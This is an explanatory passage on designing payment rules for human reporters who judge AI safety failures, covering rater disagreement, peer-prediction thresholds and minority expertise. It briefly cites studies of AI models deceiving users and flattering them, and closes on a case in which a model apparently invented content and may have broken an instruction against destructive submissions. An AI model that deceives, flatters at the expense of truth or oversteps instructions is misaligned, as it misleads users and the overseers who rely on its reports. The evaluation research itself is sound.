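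The model's most important omission is low-quality reports. It includes the skilled researchers whom the rules drive away but not the spam that the rules stop, so it can't show whether any real platform's rules do more harm than good. It does show that a rule aimed only at worthless reports is better than one that makes everybody pay, as long as it rarely rejects good reports by mistake. The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same bugs, but earlier studies that Oyama and colleagues cite suggest that this is only partly true.

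Evidence from Google supports the worry about losing skilled people. In July 2024 Google raised its largest bug bounties from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced researchers turned to more valuable bugs. Other events could have contributed, although two Google programmes that didn't raise their rewards showed no significant change. If the effect works in reverse, a network that cuts rewards or adds costs could lose its best finders even if the number of participants hardly falls.

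Oyama and colleagues suggest that a company test its own rules by comparing the money saved on bounties and review with the number of valid severe reports lost, multiplied by the cost of one successful attack. If the savings are larger, the rule has helped, since attackers can't exploit more bugs than researchers have stopped reporting; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. An evaluation network could use the same test, but it would first need to put a price on an unreported safety failure and distinguish a fall in reports from a fall in failures.

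## Failures that are ambiguous or a matter of judgement

The running example treats every case as either a failure or safe, so any disagreement must come from somebody's mistake. Real cases are often less clear. Suppose a user shows a model a business plan with a serious flaw. The model praises the plan for three paragraphs and mentions the flaw in its last sentence. Two careful reporters could disagree about whether this reply is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters the user at the expense of the truth, for at least four reasons:

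- *Noise.* One of them overlooked the last sentence.
- *A vague rule.* The policy forbids "excessive flattery" but doesn't say whether a late warning makes up for the praise.
- *Different thresholds.* Both would score the reply 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one flags everything above 0.5 and the other everything above 0.7.
- *Different values.* One thinks beginners need encouragement, and the other thinks the model owes them a frank answer.

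In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between mistakes in doing the task, vague policies and differing values. They add that the last two are hard to separate because clarifying a policy usually requires a value judgement.

Peer-based payment rules can treat the first source of disagreement as noise, because a reporter who overlooked the last sentence doesn't know it and can do no better than report what they saw. But reporters can often predict the other kinds of disagreement. Suppose half of the reporters read the policy strictly and flag the reply. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement on unrelated cases, a lenient reader who knows this earns more by flagging it too. A peer will flag this case 50% of the time, compared with 8.75% for an average case, so reporting "failure" earns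 41 cents on average and honestly reporting "safe" loses 41 cents. The calculation is the same if the half who flag the reply do so because they have a lower threshold or different values.

### How much raters disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is

(agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its numerator is also what an honest reporter earns per bonus case under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. In the running example, two careful reporters agree on 89.4% of cases but have a kappa of only 0.33.

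Ordinary people judging AI agents do worse. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 online workers read transcripts of AI agents trying to influence each other. They answered yes-or-no questions about the agents' methods, then judged whether an automatic scorer had labelled specific passages correctly. Two people who read the same transcript agreed 68% of the time about the methods (kappa 0.27) and 76% of the time about the scorer's labels (kappa 0.14). At those rates, honest reporters would earn about 12 cents per bonus case on the first task and 4 cents on the second. Workers in these pairs agreed with each other less often than with the scorer.

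DICES is a collection of 350 chatbot conversations with 123 safety ratings each. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that agreement among the raters was 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

Experts may disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Depending on the factor, real differences between replies accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in scores. Researchers usually want at least 40%. The replies all came from four mainstream models, so they may have been similar in quality, which would lower these figures even if the psychiatrists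 applied similar standards.

But their standards differed widely. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for how well they made the limits of an AI clear, including 96% of the replies that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the psychiatrist explained that a reply had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Neither was careless, and more raters would not have settled which standard was right.

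The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies to users with attention disorders. Their scores differed from their average by 0.60 points in the first group and 0.46 in the second. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a network's verdicts would be least consistent on some of its most serious cases.

AI judges can agree much more closely. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the two strongest independent judges reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply was deceptive. The paper warns that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since nobody has a correct label for these replies. The judges had identical instructions and may also have learned similar habits from similar training data.

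### Turning a graded impression into yes or no

Differences in threshold cause problems even when all reporters share the same values. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies reporters who perceive degrees of severity but can only answer yes or no. It focuses on *threshold strategies*, in which a reporter says "failure" whenever the severity exceeds some cutoff. The network can announce a cutoff, but reporters choose whichever cutoff pays them best.

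Suppose a score of 0.7 on the sycophancy scale means that the reporter finds a reply more sycophantic than 70% of all replies. As in the paper's main example, each impression is the sum of a part that all reporters share and a personal error. Both follow bell curves of the same width.

Suppose the network tells reporters to flag everything above 0.7, and a reporter scores a mildly sycophantic reply at 0.65. An honest reporter would call it safe. But a peer has a 35% chance of scoring it above 0.7, compared with 30% for a randomly chosen reply, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule "failure" earns 5 cents on average and "safe" loses 5 cents. If everyone else uses 0.7, the cutoff that pays best is about 0.56. As more reporters adjust, the cutoff falls to 0.5, where they flag half of all replies.

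Paying for simple agreement instead raises the cutoff. A reporter who scores a reply at 0.75 expects a peer to pass it 59% of the time, so reporting "safe" pays better than flagging it. The best-paid cutoff is 0.85 when everyone else uses 0.7, and 0.98 when everyone else uses 0.85, so the cutoff keeps rising until nobody flags anything.

The traditional theory misses this because it gives reporters only two possible signals, such as "above 0.7" and "below 0.7". A typical reporter above the cutoff may have good reason to flag, while one just above it does not. For a cutoff to be an equilibrium, a reporter whose impression falls exactly on it must expect the same pay from both answers. Otherwise, reporters just to one side of it would gain by switching. Let *G*(*τ*) be the chance, in the eyes of a reporter exactly at cutoff *τ*, that a peer's impression falls below it. Let *F*(*τ*) be the share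 of all impressions below it. Frongillo and colleagues show that an equilibrium requires

- *G*(*τ*) = 1/2 when the network pays for simple agreement
- *G*(*τ*) = *F*(*τ*) under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

In the bell-curve example, both conditions hold only at a cutoff of 0.5. Every other cutoff the network might announce fails, except the extremes at which everyone always gives the same answer.

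Frongillo and colleagues then ask which equilibria would last if a few reporters at a time switched to the best-paid cutoff. Under simple agreement, 0.5 is unstable: if the cutoff is even slightly off, it moves further away until everyone gives the same answer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, 0.5 is stable and the constant answers are unstable. In this example, the same is true of Frongillo and colleagues' versions of two other rules, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum and Determinant Mutual Information. These rules prevent reporters from drifting into all giving the same answer, but the network can no longer control what counts as a "failure".

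The problem is smaller when failures look very different from safe cases, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose that in the running example, failures and safe cases produce two bell curves of impressions with the same width. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, reporters then earn the most by flagging every case that seems to have more than a 5% chance of being a failure, which is the average rate. They would catch 89% of failures instead of 80%, but would also flag 11% of safe cases instead of 5%. Only 31% of their flags would be right, down from 45.7%.

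To regain some control, Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detail than the network needs:

1. Reporters give each case one of several grades, for example from 1 to 4.
2. The network pays by a version of Correlated Agreement, in which it decides beforehand which pairs of grades count as agreement.
3. It converts the grades to "failure" or "safe" afterwards, at whichever boundary it prefers.

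If equal and neighbouring grades both count as agreement, reporters in the sycophancy example settle on boundaries at about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The network can then treat only the top grade as a failure, which gives it the 0.7 cutoff it wanted. It still has only three cutoffs to choose from, and one at 0.95 would probably require more grades. Counting only identical grades as agreement works less well, because with four grades the boundaries all collapse to 0.5 unless the variance of reporters' personal errors is at most a quarter of the variance of the part they share.

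These results come from calculations and simulations, not from experiments with paid people. They also assume that all reporters perceive severity the same way, so they don't help with a reporter who sees something others can't.

### When only a few reporters can see the harm

Some harms are obvious only to people with particular knowledge. Speakers of a dialect may recognise a threat that everyone else reads as a joke, and a chemist may spot a dangerous step in a harmless-looking recipe.

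Suppose a rare kind of case contains a threat in a dialect. Speakers flag 80% of these cases. Everyone else sees nothing wrong and flags 5% of them by mistake, as with any safe case. If 2% of reporters speak the dialect, the chance that a random peer flags the case is

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%.

This is below the average flagging rate of 8.75%, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a speaker who correctly flags the threat loses 2.3 cents on average, while one who hides it gains 2.3 cents. Speakers earn more by flagging the threat than by hiding it only when they make up more than 5% of reporters.

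The Bayesian Truth Serum can help, because it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Non-speakers who see nothing wrong predict that 5.8% of reporters will flag the case, and speakers know that most others will miss the threat. The table assumes a very large crowd that reports and predicts honestly:

| Share of speakers | Pay for a correct flag, random peers | Serum score for "failure" | Serum score for "safe" | Pay for a correct flag, speakers as peers |
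|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.3 cents | +0.01 | +0.01 | +71 cents |
| 5% | 0 | +0.30 | −0.01 | +71 cents |
| 10% | +3.8 cents | +0.62 | −0.05 | +71 cents |

The serum makes flagging clearly worthwhile when 5% of reporters are speakers, but not when 2% are, because the speakers' flags then barely exceed what people predicted. It also needs far more reporters than a normal panel has. With 5 speakers among 100 reporters, a real threat gets about nine flags and a safe case about five, but chance typically changes each count by two or three.

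Pairing speakers with each other works whatever their share, as long as the network can find enough of them. The network has to identify the speakers, and an impostor could claim to be one. A small pool also makes collusion easier, because the same few people are repeatedly paired. If speakers share a mistake, such as reading a harmless phrase as a threat, the network pays them for that too.

Demographic categories are a crude way to form such groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that people's individual rating habits or moral values predict their safety ratings better than demographics do. A short test of whether reporters understand the dialect would probably work better than asking where they come from.

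The standard used to judge raters can also change who looks unreliable. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied ratings of harm in AI-generated images and measured how well each group's scores tracked severity. Black raters' scores tracked it worst when the rest of the crowd defined severity, but not when experts with written guidelines did. The paper suggests that the guidelines may have covered harms to marginalised groups that the crowd tended to miss. Peer-based pay judges raters against the crowd, so it could underpay Black raters for judgments that the guidelines support.

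### Asking experts what others will miss

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) starts from the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people say Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who knows the answer also knows what most people will say.

Kong and Schoenebeck use this knowledge to test expertise. They assume that people who know more, or work harder, can predict the answers of those who know less. Under their mechanisms, reporters give their own verdict and can also predict the verdicts of less informed people. A dialect speaker could report "failure, but an outsider would say safe". The network then pays more for information from higher levels of expertise, but only for what it adds to information from the lower levels.

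Their example of essay grading shows why the network has to separate the levels. Half of the essays are good. Graders judge quality correctly 70% of the time if they are careful, writing style 90% of the time, and length every time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two graders would earn 8 cents per bonus case if both judged quality, 32 cents if both judged only style, and 50 cents if both judged only length. If the network knew each essay's style and length and compared only essays that matched on both, graders would earn nothing for reporting those features and about 5 cents for judging quality. The same could apply to sycophancy, where anyone can see that a reply praises a plan enthusiastically, but finding out whether the plan deserves the praise takes work.

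The method still needs more than one expert, since it scores expert verdicts against each other. One version works with few cases but requires the network to know in advance how the levels of expertise are related. Another learns this from the reports but needs many cases, so a dialect threat that appears once a year wouldn't provide enough data.

### Reporters with different habits

Some reporters differ consistently from others on every case, for example because they are stricter. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) extends Correlated Agreement to such reporters. The network groups people by their pattern of errors, then works out which verdicts count as agreement for each pair of groups. A strict grader's B can then count as agreeing with a lenient grader's A, so both can earn full pay.

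With a fixed number of groups, the number of reports needed grows in proportion to the number of reporters. It would grow with the square of that number if the network had to learn how every reporter relates to every other. Grouping also weakens the guarantee. A joint strategy could beat honesty, but by no more than the error from grouping unlike people together plus the error from estimating the groups' habits. On eight real datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that the error from grouping was small even with few groups.

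This can protect reporters whose values differ from the majority's. In one of their examples, one pair of people tends to give the opposite answers to another pair. When members of different pairs are matched, paying for identical verdicts would cost each of them up to 30 cents per bonus case for being honest. The new rule learns that their disagreement is informative and pays them the same amount instead. But a saboteur who reverses every verdict can still earn full pay, as under ordinary Correlated Agreement, because the network learns only how the groups' answers are related and not which group is right.

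It also doesn't solve the dialect problem. Speakers and non-speakers agree on most ordinary failures, so the network would learn to reward them for matching, and a speaker would still lose money by flagging a threat that the peer can't see. The psychiatrists' ratings show another limit. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 and the lenient one a 4 on 163 of 360 replies, when chance would predict about 157. The rule would count this pair as agreement but pay very little for it, because someone who nearly always gives a 2 reveals almost nothing about a particular reply.

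### Narrower questions

The obvious remedy for vague rules is to write a more precise policy. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers judged whether AI models had deceived users about software tasks. For one kind of deception, they asked whether the model had recognised that a task was impossible, or its requirements contradictory, and still given a misleading final answer. They agreed on 92% of those replies and 90% of replies involving a second kind. These rates are much higher than the 68% and 76% in *Inter-Agent Influence*, but researchers on the same project were judging different material, so the wording of the question explains at most part of the difference.

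A more controlled test gives less reason for optimism. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the instructions for AI judges without using any human ratings. This made the judges agree with each other more on one of three datasets, but it did not detectably improve their agreement with people on any of them. A network that measured its policy by how well reporters agreed could therefore make the policy clearer without making it better. *RubricBench* (2026) describes an AI-written scoring guide that put following instructions above safety, which led to the approval of content that broke the rules. Human judges also struggled when they had to use poor AI-written guides.

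*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a graded measure of sycophancy with three parts, developed over four studies for human and AI raters. Models told to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three parts, but people tended to see one of them, excitement, as a good thing. They did not see obsequiousness that way. A network that used only the question "Is this reply sycophantic?" would mix excitement with obsequiousness.

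It could instead ask whether the reply mentioned the flaw in the business plan and whether it recommended going ahead. Reporters can answer both questions from the text. The two psychiatrists could probably have agreed on whether a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and whether it suggested professional help. They would still have disagreed about which of these was enough, but whoever writes the policy could decide that openly. But asking more questions doesn't always produce more information. The psychiatrists rated the severity and the likelihood of harm separately, yet the two scores correlated at 0.91, which suggests that both mostly reflected the same overall impression.

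Oesterling and colleagues offer a way to find where a policy needs improvement. Their software marks which of several hundred concepts, such as "mention of a weapon", appear in each conversation. It then finds simple rules that predict each rater's verdicts and compares those rules with the ones that predict the experts' verdicts. The rules predicted between 71% and 83% of AI raters' verdicts.

In DICES, the method found three kinds of disagreement. Some raters had misread the task and flagged conversations because the user was offensive, even when the model answered safely. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The first problem needs clearer instructions. The other two are gaps in the policy, and paying raters to agree would have hidden them.

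### Combining verdicts from different groups

A network usually combines its verdicts by majority vote. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES dataset had their own rules identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended tea for a cough. College-educated raters flagged this as medical advice, but raters with less education did not. The researchers don't claim that education caused the difference, but a majority vote would have hidden it whatever the cause.

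Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. An evaluation network could likewise confirm a failure only when different groups of reporters support the verdict.

Suppose two groups of equal size vote on two cases. In the first case, 90% of one group and 20% of the other vote "failure". In the second, 55% of each group does. Both cases get 55% of the total vote, but only the second has a majority in each group. Requiring support from both groups makes it harder for one faction, or someone with many accounts, to impose a verdict. But it also leaves the first case unresolved, and it would reject the dialect threat, which 80% of speakers flag but almost nobody else does.

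Oesterling and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite. They would add rules specific to underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that a flag from any group counts. This would catch the dialect threat, but also anything that a single group flags by mistake. A network could use the two approaches at different stages. It would send a case to someone with the relevant knowledge after a strong signal from any group, but would announce that a contested behaviour is a failure only if support was broad. However, if pay depended on broad support, reporters would again earn more by guessing what the other group thinks.

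### When the spread of opinion is the answer

Even a perfect payment rule can only make people report their opinions honestly. If everyone on a panel believes that Florida is the closest state to Africa, their honest verdict will be wrong. In the experiments with written answers, peer-based scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities. A token vote on whether Zelensky wore a suit produced a 93% majority without showing what the voters thought. Critics can fairly object that a network like this measures what its reporters believe, while its customers want to know whether a model is safe.

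For some failures, though, there may be no further fact for the reporters to discover. If people who understand the business plan, have read the whole reply and know the policy still disagree about whether the praise was excessive, their disagreement is useful information. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such disagreement when training and testing AI models. If one psychiatrist gives a strict 2 and another a lenient 4, the average of 3 represents neither view. The developer learns more from hearing that the reply meets one standard and fails another, and why.

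This reply doesn't apply to every split vote. Whether a phrase is a threat in a certain dialect is a question that speakers of that dialect can answer, and publishing a poll in which 90% of people say "safe" would mislead readers. The network has to decide whether to ask for people's own views or for the correct application of a policy. Mishra and colleagues use a diverse crowd for the first and trained raters for the second.

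A distribution of opinion also depends on whose opinions it includes. Reporters in an open network choose to join, and someone with 20 of its 100 accounts controls a fifth of the result. Peer-based pay distorts the distribution further if it shifts everyone's threshold for calling something a failure. For these questions, a network could pay a flat fee to a random sample of the people whose views matter, such as the model's users.

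The network could pay its regular reporters to predict how users will judge a reply. "Is this reply sycophantic?" may have no correct answer, but the network can measure what share of 200 randomly chosen users call it sycophantic. It could survey users on a few cases chosen at random and score the reporters' predictions with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Reporters would then have a reason to learn what users think, whatever their peers say.

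For the Philadelphia tip, this would mean asking at least three questions. The first is whether the model invented what it wrote, which can be checked in the logs. The second is whether the tip broke the instruction against submitting "anything destructive". Someone has to interpret that instruction, though Anthropic could make it clearer for future tests by rewriting it. The third is how serious the tip was. The network could report the views of police officers, AI developers and the public separately, since a single average would mostly reflect how many of each it had asked.
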